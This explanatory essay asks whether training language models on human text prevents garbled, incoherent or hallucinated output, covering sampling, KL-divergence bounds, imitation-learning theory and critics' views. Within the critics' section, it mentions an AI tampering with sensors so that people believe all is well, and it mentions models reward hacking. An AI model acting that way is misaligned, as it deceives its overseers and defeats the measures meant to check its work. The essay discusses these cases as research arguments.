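# Does training on human text keep a model from producing nonsense? The in-distribution argument and its limits

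## What the claim says: training distributions, sampling and kinds of nonsense

According to the in-distribution argument, a language model trained to match human-written text will produce text of the same kind, and so will not produce nonsense. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, a model given the words "The city of Paris is" might well continue "known for its stunning architecture". This fits the argument because it is true and the sort of thing people write. But when a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok for a PDF in August 2026, the reply began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026). This does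 not fit the argument, because people don't write like that.

The in-distribution argument is a claim about probabilities, so neither one bad reply nor a million good ones would settle whether it is true. Its meaning depends on where those probabilities come from and what happens to them before a word appears on the screen.

### From text to probabilities and back

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens or more. At each position in a training text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

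The training program then looks up which token actually came next and computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

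Suppose the vocabulary has four words, "cats", "dogs", "bark" and "sleep", and every text is two words long. After "dogs", a half-trained model might compute the scores below. The temperature columns apply later, when the model generates text.

| Next word after "dogs" | Score | Probability | Log loss if this word comes next | Probability at temperature 2 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
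| bark | 4 | 71.8% | 0.33 | 54.8% | 88.1% |
| sleep | 3 | 26.4% | 1.33 | 33.3% | 11.9% |
| cats | 0 | 1.3% | 4.33 | 7.4% | 0.03% |
| dogs | −1 | 0.5% | 5.33 | 4.5% | 0.004% |

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. If this model opens with "dogs" half the time and gives "bark" a probability of 0.718 after "dogs", then "dogs bark" gets 0.5 × 0.718, or about 36%. A real vocabulary also includes a marker for the end of the text, so that the probabilities of texts of every length can add up to one. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model in this sense as a probability distribution over all strings.

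The model is supposed to match the training distribution, which gives the probability that the process behind the training data produces each possible text. For a large model, that process consists of many people writing and the developers collecting and filtering the results. Nobody can write this distribution down, so the developers have only a sample from it.

To generate text, the software uses the model to compute probabilities for the next token, picks one at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. This random choice is called sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. A model is autoregressive if each token it generates depends on all the earlier ones, including the ones it generated itself.

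Most systems also have a temperature setting. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. In the toy model, the chance of a garbled pair such as "dogs cats" or "dogs dogs" is 1.8% at temperature 1, 11.9% at temperature 2 and about 0.03% at temperature 0.5, with no change in what the model has learned. The lecture notes *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) include a sample from the open model Mistral-7B at temperature 3, in which a voice on the telephone "must really fall within one half a planet west". Strictly, then, the in-distribution argument applies only to sampling at temperature 1, because any other setting changes the probabilities the model was trained to produce.

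### Why it cannot be a claim about what is possible

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A tempting version of the argument is that nonsense lies outside the support because people don't write it, so a model that learned from people cannot produce it.

That version is wrong because the output layer raises e to the power of each token's score, and the result is positive however low the score is. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) notes that the softmax "always returns positive values", so every token in the vocabulary can always come next. In the toy model, all sixteen two-word texts are possible, including "bark bark". With a real vocabulary, so are Grok's planets and *Hamlet* with its words in reverse order. Any model with this kind of output layer, however good, assigns a positive probability to every string its vocabulary can spell,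 up to the longest the system allows.

*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) avoids this by replacing the softmax with entmax, a related function that can give some words a probability of exactly zero. The more common remedy leaves the model unchanged and cuts off the tail during sampling. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the two standard methods: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scales up those of the tokens it kept. After "dogs", top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both remove the garbled pairs, leaving "bark" at 73% and "sleep" at 27%.

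Truncation helps in practice, but it doesn't make the claim about support true. It works on one token at a time, while whether a text makes sense depends on the whole text. Two sentences can contradict each other without an improbable word in either. Truncation also removes things people do write. "Dogs" followed by "cats" is garbled in a two-word world but good English in a list of pets. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "exclusion rate" for the share of tokens in real human text that a given cut would have ruled out.

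The remaining claim is that the total probability of nonsense is small. That total can matter even when each nonsensical token is very unlikely, because there are so many of them. If 49,000 of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary would be absurd at a given point, and each has a probability of one in ten million, their combined probability is about 0.5%. At that rate, an answer of a thousand tokens would contain about five absurd ones. This is the "tail risk" that *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) attributes to softmax sampling, and it is why developers use truncation.

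### What a usual draw looks like

If the argument is about where the probability lies, it matters that most of it is usually spread over texts other than the most probable one.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are roughly 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails and only one with 100 heads, so in practice nobody sees 100 heads. The typical set is the set of outputs whose probability is close to what a random draw usually has. For long sequences, nearly all draws fall in this set, but the most probable sequence often does not.

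Text behaves similarly. In machine translation, a model's most probable output is often the empty string. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) set out to explain this in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They asked people to rate stories and summaries that models had produced using several methods of choosing tokens. The highest-rated texts had a probability close to the average for random draws from the model, as did the human-written originals. The lowest-rated texts tended to be more probable than that. So "in-distribution" is best read as "like a usual draw" rather than "as probable as possible". Checking whether a given text fits that description is harder, and there are several competing measures for it.

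But the model has a typical set too. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves a version of the coin result for language models. A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability. In a long sampled text, the average surprise almost certainly ends up close to the average implied by the model's own probabilities along the way. Only a vanishing fraction of all grammatical strings meet this condition. In the paper's experiments with the open models GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, samples obeyed the law even where very long ones turned repetitive and ungrammatical, so a text can be typical of the model and still be bad. The in-distribution argument holds only if the model's typical outputs are also typical of the training distribution, which the law of large numbers does not guarantee.

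### Garbled, incoherent, hallucinated

"Nonsense" covers at least three different failures, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Garbled output is a string that no competent writer would produce, such as word salad or endless repetition. Examples include Grok's planets and a question ChatGPT asked a user in February 2024, "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth", quoted in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the ChatGPT incident to a bug in the step that chooses tokens, where the software produced wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips. A defender of the argument can fairly set this incident aside, since the fault lay outside the learned probabilities. Gizmodo found no confirmed cause for Grok's planets, so they aren't evidence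 for either side.

Incoherent output consists of well-formed sentences that contradict each other or don't follow from one another. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes a video in which a content creator asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The voice repeatedly spells the word correctly, with its four e's, and then says there are three. Each sentence would be unremarkable in another conversation, but here they contradict each other.

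A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no basis. The same video has one of these. The voice identified its underlying model as GPT-6, and an OpenAI employee later explained that it was an older model called GPT-Live-1. Nothing in the sentence gives the error away. Someone would have to know the facts about OpenAI's products to catch it. (For models that produce images, the word usually means a sample that the data could not contain.)

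The three kinds of nonsense differ in how often they appear in human text. Word salad is rare in print, contradictions are fairly common, and confident false statements are very common. The web also contains spam, bad machine translations, keyboard mashing, conspiracy theories and quite a lot of deliberate nonsense verse. A model that perfectly matched the web's text would produce all of this as often as it occurs there, and would still be fully in-distribution. Being in-distribution therefore makes a model's output sensible only to the extent that the training data are sensible. Developers filter their data partly for this reason. They also train chatbots further after building the base model, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and so moves the model away from the distribution it first learned.

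### How far apart two distributions are

To say that a model "matches" its training distribution, or nearly does, takes a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words: draw outcomes from P, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under P than under Q. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

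Log loss is this quantity plus a constant. Say that in the training distribution "dogs" precedes "bark" 75% of the time and "sleep" 25%. The toy model's average log loss after "dogs" is then 0.581 nats. No model can do better than 0.562, the constant in this case, because the next word is uncertain. The difference, 0.019, is the KL divergence from the data to the model. As Meister and colleagues note in their paper on the paradox, reducing the log loss is therefore the same as reducing this divergence.

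The order of P and Q matters a lot. Suppose there are only two outcomes, sense and nonsense. The data contain 99.9% sense and 0.1% nonsense, and a terrible model produces each half the time.

KL(data‖model) = 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.5) ≈ 0.69

KL(model‖data) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76

If the nonsense in the data shrinks towards zero, the first number stays at about 0.69 while the second grows without limit. Training on log loss minimises the first number, which is an average over the data. It rises directly when the model fails to predict sensible text, but only indirectly when the model adds nonsense. The second is an average over the model's output, so all the nonsense the model produces counts in full.

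*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes an extreme case, in which an excellent image model is mixed with white noise so that 99 samples in 100 are noise. The log loss on a whole image gets worse by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats. Even on small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, models can differ by thousands of nats, so a penalty of this size would hardly show, though anyone who drew ten samples would notice the noise at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the same penalty averages less than 0.005 nats per token. Nearly all of it would fall on the first few tokens, because once a text has begun sensibly, the mixture predicts the rest about as well as the excellent model does. This theoretical example shows that a model can have a good average loss and still produce mostly noise, but not that training tends to produce such models.

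## The case that training on human data keeps outputs sensible

The case for the in-distribution argument starts from models that people have trained, whereas the mixture of an excellent image model with white noise is hypothetical. Katja Grace (2022) makes a version of the argument with pictures of faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

### Noses, boredom and green goo

Grace looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. One step in that argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who holds that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI with all but one of them could still cause a disaster. An AI that lacked only our dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever.

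Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. On thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows computer-generated faces, Grace saw almost none with blatant errors, and the essay reproduces eight of them without cherry-picking. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values might forget boredom. A program fitted to many examples is more likely to get many features slightly wrong than to omit one. Yudkowsky's case of a value missing altogether is poor evidence about the effect of such small errors. Grace suggests that many value systems close to ours might also lead to a good future, and that a trained AI could easily end up with one of them.

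Grace concedes that one face on the site consisted of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such cases very rare if they cared to. Grace also concedes that a finite number of examples leaves some error in what the program learns, and that an AI that understood its situation might only pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Critics have added that the image a program scores as most face-like may look nothing like a face, but this objection applies to optimising for a score rather than to sampling.

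The step from faces to text has its own weakness because of how the website makes its faces. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) from the chipmaker Nvidia. In GAN training, a second network learns to tell generated images from photographs, and the generator learns to fool it. Green goo is easy to spot, so training directly penalizes a generator that produces it. Log loss doesn't include a check like this on the model's own output.

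*A note on the evaluation of generative models* shows the difference by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data that form several clusters. Minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, as log loss does, gives a wide bell that covers all the clusters and much of the empty space between them. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure related to GAN training, gives a narrow bell that fits one cluster well and ignores the others. So when a model can't fit its data exactly, it is more likely to produce things the data never contained if it is trained with log loss than if it is trained to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

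StyleGAN's raw faces are also worse than the website suggests. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that they often contain artifacts, such as flower-like patches on the head. The usual remedy is truncation, which moves each sample part of the way towards an average face. This removes virtually all the artifacts but makes the faces more alike, with flatter lighting, less facial hair and lighter skin. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, suggests that truncation helps because the training photographs include few examples of some kinds of image, and a generator is likely to learn those badly. If the website uses truncation, its faces look clean partly for that reason, as text does with top-p sampling.

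### Why a text might grow more normal

Nearly every text has words in a grammatical order, just as nearly every face has a nose. A model that treated word order as optional would have a higher loss on nearly every training example. If it gave half its probability to scrambled texts, the properly ordered ones would have to share the other half, and its average loss per text would be at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than necessary. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the model to stop making such a common error.

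Martin Randall, a commenter in an online debate about GPT models, argues that text should become more normal as a model writes it. Others in the debate held that a model drifts further from its training data with every token. Randall points out that the prompt (the text the user supplies) is itself unusual. Hardly any of the training data consists of prompts to a language model, and few documents open by announcing a rap battle between two fictional worlds. People choose prompts to get something they want, while training shapes the responses only to resemble the training data. Randall concludes that once a model is reliable enough, its error rate should fall as the text gets longer. But Randall adds that prompts might be more normal than responses, because people find out by trial and error which prompts work, and nobody filters the responses in the same way.

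Training on human text can keep outputs sensible only if the model can recover from its own mistakes. A commenter on the online post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* expects trouble with long outputs but grants that a model can recover from errors in grammar. The internet is full of small ones followed by correct text, so a model can learn to continue correctly after making one. The commenter expects more trouble where people do their thinking in private. A scientific paper, for example, rarely includes the mistakes made along the way, so it offers few examples of recovering from them.

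Experiments with base models have so far gone against Randall's prediction. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave models of up to 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the models' average log loss (their surprise at the actual next token) stayed flat or fell slightly from the start of a passage to its end. On their own text, their entropy (the average surprise a model assigns to its own next token) kept rising, and text with too much entropy tends to look incoherent. Larger models did only slightly better on articles and stories, but more clearly better on programs. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, had earlier found the same drift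 in GPT-2, which behaved as if it had about 24 plausible choices for each next word of human text, but about 61 in its own long outputs.

The prompts in the newer experiment were ordinary human text, so it doesn't show whether a model given a strange prompt would return to normal text. Randall's prediction also applies only above some threshold of reliability, which these models may not have reached. But the remedies pose a problem for the in-distribution argument. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) both reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, which means the models became steadier by matching their training distribution less closely.

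### A limit on the probability of nonsense

The in-distribution argument also has an exact version, which follows from the definition of KL divergence. Suppose the training distribution contains no nonsense at all, and let q be the probability that the model produces a nonsensical text. The model's probabilities for all the sensible texts then add up to 1 − q instead of 1. At best, the model gives each sensible text 1 − q times its true probability, and the divergence is −ln(1 − q). If the model also misjudges how common the various sensible texts are, the divergence is larger:

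KL(data‖model) = −ln(1 − q) + KL(data‖model when sensible)

The last term compares the data with the model's output after somebody has thrown out the nonsense. It can't be negative, so −ln(1 − q) is at most the whole divergence, and therefore

q ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(data‖model)).

In the toy model, the garbled continuations of "dogs" had a probability of 1.8%, and the divergence was 0.019 nats. These continuations account for 0.018 nats of the divergence, and the remaining 0.001 comes from a slightly wrong balance between "bark" and "sleep".

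The limit holds for any kind of model and any definition of nonsense that excludes everything in the data. It does not give the same protection against confident falsehoods, because human text contains many of them. If the data contain a little nonsense, the limit is higher but still applies. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, the model can produce nonsense at most 9.5% of the time if the data contain none, and at most about 12.8% of the time if 1% of the data is nonsense.

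The formula uses the divergence over the whole text, which is the sum of the divergences at each token, so even a small error per token adds up. The table gives the highest probability of nonsense that the formula allows.

| KL divergence per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.001 nats | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
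| 0.00001 nats | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If the model diverges from its data by 0.01 nats per token, the limit on nonsense is useful for a short sentence but rules out almost nothing for a text of 1,000 tokens. To guarantee at most 1% nonsense at that length, the divergence would have to be a thousand times smaller, or 0.00001 nats per token.

Nobody can calculate a real model's divergence directly because, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle*, it depends on the true probabilities of human text, which are unknown. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) provides a way to estimate it. The paper fits a formula to the losses of many models, and one constant in the formula represents the loss that an ideal model would still have. Subtracting that constant from a real model's loss gives an estimate of its divergence per token. The estimate is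 only as good as the formula's extrapolation to an ideal model, which nobody has built.

These percentages are ceilings, since a model could have a large divergence and still produce no nonsense if it erred only about which sensible texts are more common. But no formula that uses the divergence alone can give a lower ceiling, because some models reach this one. For example, if the good component of the mixture with 99% noise is perfect and never produces noise, the mixture's divergence is ln 100, and the formula gives exactly 99%. A stronger guarantee needs another fact about the models that training produces.

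### What rare nonsense costs

The formula also shows that training penalises rare nonsense only slightly. A model that produces nonsense in 1% of its texts and is otherwise perfect has a divergence of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per text. Misjudging a single word choice can add as much to the divergence. Suppose writers use "big" and "large" equally often at some point in a text, but the model gives them probabilities of 57% and 43%. That error alone adds about 0.01 nats. A text of a thousand tokens can contain hundreds of such choices, and correcting two errors of this size would lower the loss more than removing the nonsense.

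Braverman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a small loss per token gives little control over long outputs. Their proof uses a milder version of the noisy mixture, with only a small share of random text. So the pressure that removes noseless faces and scrambled sentences is strong while those failures are common but weakens as they become rare, which may be one reason an occasional face of green goo survives.

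Defenders of the argument can reply that people rarely sample text without a prompt, and that a sensible prompt makes some kinds of nonsense much less likely. Even the mixture with 99% noise continues a sensible opening almost as well as its good component would.

Suppose the good component gives a typical prompt token a probability of 1 in 20, and the noise gives every token 1 in 50,000. Each prompt token then multiplies the odds in favour of the good component by 2,500. The odds start at 1 to 99, reach about 25 to 1 after one token and pass 60,000 to 1 after two. A user who typed even a short question would almost never see the noise.

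This reply applies only to nonsense that would already have been visible in the prompt, so it doesn't address a model that writes well for 400 tokens and then starts producing nonsense. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes that model from a better one. The KL limit is also an average over prompts, weighted by how often they occur in the data, so it gives no assurance about any particular strange prompt.

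### When length need not matter

A result about imitation learning avoids the growth with length but requires stronger assumptions. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action. Language-model training is behaviour cloning in which the experts are human writers and each action is the next token.

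Older theory was discouraging about long tasks. A cloned driver who drifts a little ends up on a part of the road where the expert never drove, and has no example to follow there. In the worst case, the total cost of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, and a popular formula for language models has the chance of a correct answer shrinking exponentially. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that training on log loss can avoid growth with length altogether. Their proof measures the distance between two distributions over whole texts with the squared Hellinger distance,

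H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum runs over all texts x. Unlike KL divergence, it can never exceed 2. Suppose training picks, from M candidate models, the one with the lowest log loss on n texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H²(model, data) ≤ 2 · ln(M/δ) / n.

The length of the texts doesn't appear in the formula. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that for any score between 0 and 1 that rates a whole text, such as a rating for coherence, the model's average is at most H below the average for the data. If sensible texts score 1 and nonsensical ones 0, the model's rate of nonsense exceeds that of the data by at most H, however long the texts are.

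The guarantee requires that the number of candidates not grow with length, which is plausible for language models because they use the same parameters at every position. It also requires the score to stay within a fixed range for the whole text. A single verdict per text meets this condition, but a count of absurd words doesn't, so that count can still rise with length. Training must come close to the lowest possible loss, and the training texts must be independent draws from the process the model is supposed to copy.

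Even if all this holds, the number of texts required is enormous. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln M is about 11 billion. The formula then requires about 220 trillion training texts to bring H down to 1%. This count is crude, and networks usually learn from far fewer examples than it implies. Still, the theorem explains why length need not matter but does not guarantee a low rate of nonsense for any existing model.

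The hardest condition to meet is that one candidate must match the training distribution exactly. For a language model, some setting of its parameters would have to reproduce the next-token probabilities of everyone whose writing is in the data, including mathematicians halfway through a proof. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where this condition fails. The best candidate is close to the data at every length, but training on log loss selects a different one, whose squared distance from the data grows in proportion to length until it reaches a constant. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001 and the texts are 1,000 tokens long, the selected model's can be on the order of 0.1. They also prove that no training method that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this kind of growth in general. A method that compares whole texts can avoid it, but takes an impractical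 amount of computation.

How much this matters depends on how a model falls short. Foster and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the mismatch is small in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to texts that do occur. Nobody knows whether large language models meet that standard on human text.

In an experiment with a simple language, Foster and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type network to close sequences of brackets in the right order. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate it, so an exact match was possible. The copy made more mistakes as the sequences got longer, whereas copies in a simulated walking task and an Atari game had done no worse on runs of 500 steps than on runs of 50. The researchers attribute the bracket result to the task itself. Longer sequences required the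 first network to be more complex, as the growing size of its parameters suggested, and a more complex network takes more examples to copy. Much human writing is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a long proof or novel has more unfinished points to resolve than a short one.

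## Four rival views and what each predicts

Critics of the in-distribution argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Most accept that a model's ordinary output resembles human text. Some deny that this makes the output true, and others deny that the resemblance lasts through a long answer. Others doubt that the resemblance is much evidence about outputs selected for a high score, or about answers to questions unlike anything in the training data.

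### Plausible is not true

Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that when a language model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it is really answering a question about which words are likely to come next, given how people write, rather than a question about history. It does the same task when it continues "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", or "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". It matters to the reader that the first is a fact about the physical world, the second a fact about a novel, and the third just a line in a rhyme, but these differences play no part in the model's task.

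Shanahan argues that because training fits a model to what people write, it ensures that an answer has the right form but not that it is true. The answer will still often be true, because people have often written the truth, and Shanahan grants that a model can draw on the expertise of many writers at once. But suppose someone asks where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born. The training data may not contain the answer, while thousands of biographies in it show that the name of a town belongs there.

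Shanahan thinks further training changes this only a little. If half the public adores a politician called Boris Frump and the other half loathes him, a base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or a crude insult, with equal probability. After reinforcement learning based on human ratings, it might say "well-known politician" instead. The question is then which likely words the raters would also approve of. Shanahan accepts that such training can improve accuracy, but presumably it does so only where the raters can recognise an accurate answer.

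Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects some readers' interpretation of the earlier paper, that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and could never have beliefs. A robot with a camera can check whether a pot is full of water, while a simple chatbot can't, and Shanahan finds talk of belief more appropriate as systems gain vision, web access and bodies. So the view applies most directly to a model that answers from its training alone, and less directly to a chatbot that looks up the botanist.

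In *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023), Erich Grunewald objects that the training task doesn't determine what happens inside a model, since predicting text well may require representing what the text is about. Grunewald cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network on records of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This counts against Shanahan's stronger claim, that a language model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. The weaker claim still holds, because wherever people usually write something false, predicting the truth would raise the log loss.

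### Drift

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on Twitter in 2023 that models go wrong because they produce text one token at a time. A model's fit is never exact, so each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and in LeCun's formula these chances compound with length. Better training reduces the chance per token but can't eliminate it. LeCun concluded that solving the problem would require a model that is as fluent as today's but not autoregressive.

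One mistake leads to others only if the model builds on it. A commenter who found LeCun's argument convincing gave chess as an example. Books of chess analysis, like scientific papers, rarely include mistakes and their corrections. So if a model accidentally writes that White has lost the queen, it will probably continue as if the queen were gone. Its advice may then be useless for the actual position, even if it would make sense without the queen.

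LeCun's formula is about correct answers, so a chess analysis with a missing queen could be wrong and still be in perfect English to the last line. Only a stronger version of his view predicts that long outputs become garbled. The rising entropy that Cao, Valiant and Liang measured in base models is more relevant to that version than to LeCun's own.

Both versions assume that the model works alone. Other commenters replied that people would also go wrong if they relied only on their own predictions, and that people avoid this by checking the world as they go. A model can do something similar if its output alternates with search results, error messages or a user's replies.

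### Search

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace's argument about faces in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They accept that AI systems are good at drawing samples from an existing distribution, but argue that people will want AI to do some things better than anyone has ever done them, and no training set contains examples of that. The obvious alternative is to search for outputs that get a high score, but the image a program scores as most face-like is not a face.

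Grace had suggested that small errors in what an AI learns might be harmless. Jenner and Treutlein agree about one kind of small error. Suppose a program scores essays, and every score is within ε of the essay's true quality. A search returns the essay with the highest score, and

quality of chosen essay ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of best essay − ε ≥ quality of best essay − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the chosen essay has the highest score. If scores run from 0 to 10 and are never off by more than half a point, the chosen essay is at most one point worse than the best one.

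On this view, the worrying errors are tiny for most outputs and enormous for a few. Suppose there are a million possible essays and the program scores them all accurately except for one page of gibberish, which it rates above the rest. Someone who picks an essay at random will get the gibberish one time in a million, but someone who picks the highest-scoring essay will get it every time.

Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI that tampers with sensors so that people believe all is well. If the score is human approval, successful tampering scores as highly as real success. More ratings wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect prediction of what people would approve of doesn't measure what is good for them.

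Defenders of Grace answered that the search for a high score doesn't have to be so extreme. An image generator can combine a score with a model of what images usually look like, to produce a normal picture that also scores well. One critic replied that this trades quality for typicality, and that the loss is small for faces because the data contain so many of them. The critic predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces, and then steered towards faces by a score, would struggle to produce any that weren't nightmarish.

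### Near the data only

That last prediction assumes that a model is bad at producing what its training data lacked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued more generally since the 1990s that neural networks do well within the range of their examples and tend to break down outside it. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he recalls training small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks could copy some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training examples never had a 1 in the last place. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus applied the same argument to language models that reason step by step.

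In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a 2026 experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one place to another. Researchers at Tufts University compared robot-control models related to language models with a hybrid that plans by explicit rules. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which were new to all of them, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never finished. But even the best of the others had failed about two times in three on the familiar puzzle, so their failure on the harder one is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity.

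Marcus's more recent comments are less certain. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence. But he wrote that it could also owe its success to artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, and might not generalize beyond fields where a machine can check the answer. OpenAI had published too little about its method to tell.

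François Chollet has changed position more clearly. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7% on the first version. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". Systems like o3 write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) says that large-scale training on data alone "has plateaued on true generalization".

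In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) grant that reasoning models can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from their existing knowledge, provided that knowledge covers the wider field. They still hold that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how much relevant knowledge the training data contain. They say current systems can reliably automate a task if the data cover its field well and the answers can be checked.

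By this standard even a new theorem can count as near the data, because mathematics is well documented and software can check proofs. That makes the view more plausible but harder to test. Chollet and colleagues have direct evidence of coverage in one case. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on grids of bare numbers, it referred to the numbers by the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Such clues are rare, and anyone who infers coverage from success can attribute every success to coverage. To make a prediction, supporters of the view have to say beforehand which inputs are far from the data. Chollet's team attempted this with ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, it tests whether a system can learn in truly unfamiliar situations without background knowledge or hints.

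### Which views fit together

Of these critics, only LeCun denies that ordinary samples stay close to the training distribution, and only for long outputs. Shanahan can accept this claim and still conclude that readers have to check the facts. Jenner and Treutlein also accept it, but conclude that it gives little reassurance about systems meant to outperform people. Chollet and Marcus hold that good output near the training data shows that the data were good, and gives no reason to expect good output elsewhere.

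In mild forms, all four views could be true at once. Jay Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, combines two of them. Kruer argues that models generalise well only to tasks close to those they trained on, and that small changes to a task lead to failure or to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was for. Kruer considers pure mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, the best case for models because a theorem is already an exact specification and it is hard to get an invalid proof past the proof checker Lean. Drift is also easy to combine with the view that models work only near their training data, since a model's own mistakes can make the text so far unlike that data.

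The strong forms are harder to reconcile. Tampering with sensors undetected would take skill in a situation that human text hardly covers. If models fail whenever they go beyond their training data, they can exploit a faulty score only in crude ways, and the scenario that most worries Jenner and Treutlein doesn't arise. They think AI development without major advances in alignment would probably end in catastrophe, whereas LeCun expects alignment to be manageable.

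The table applies each view to five situations, including some that its holders didn't discuss. "Sensible if sampled" means sensible as long as nobody selects outputs for a high score.

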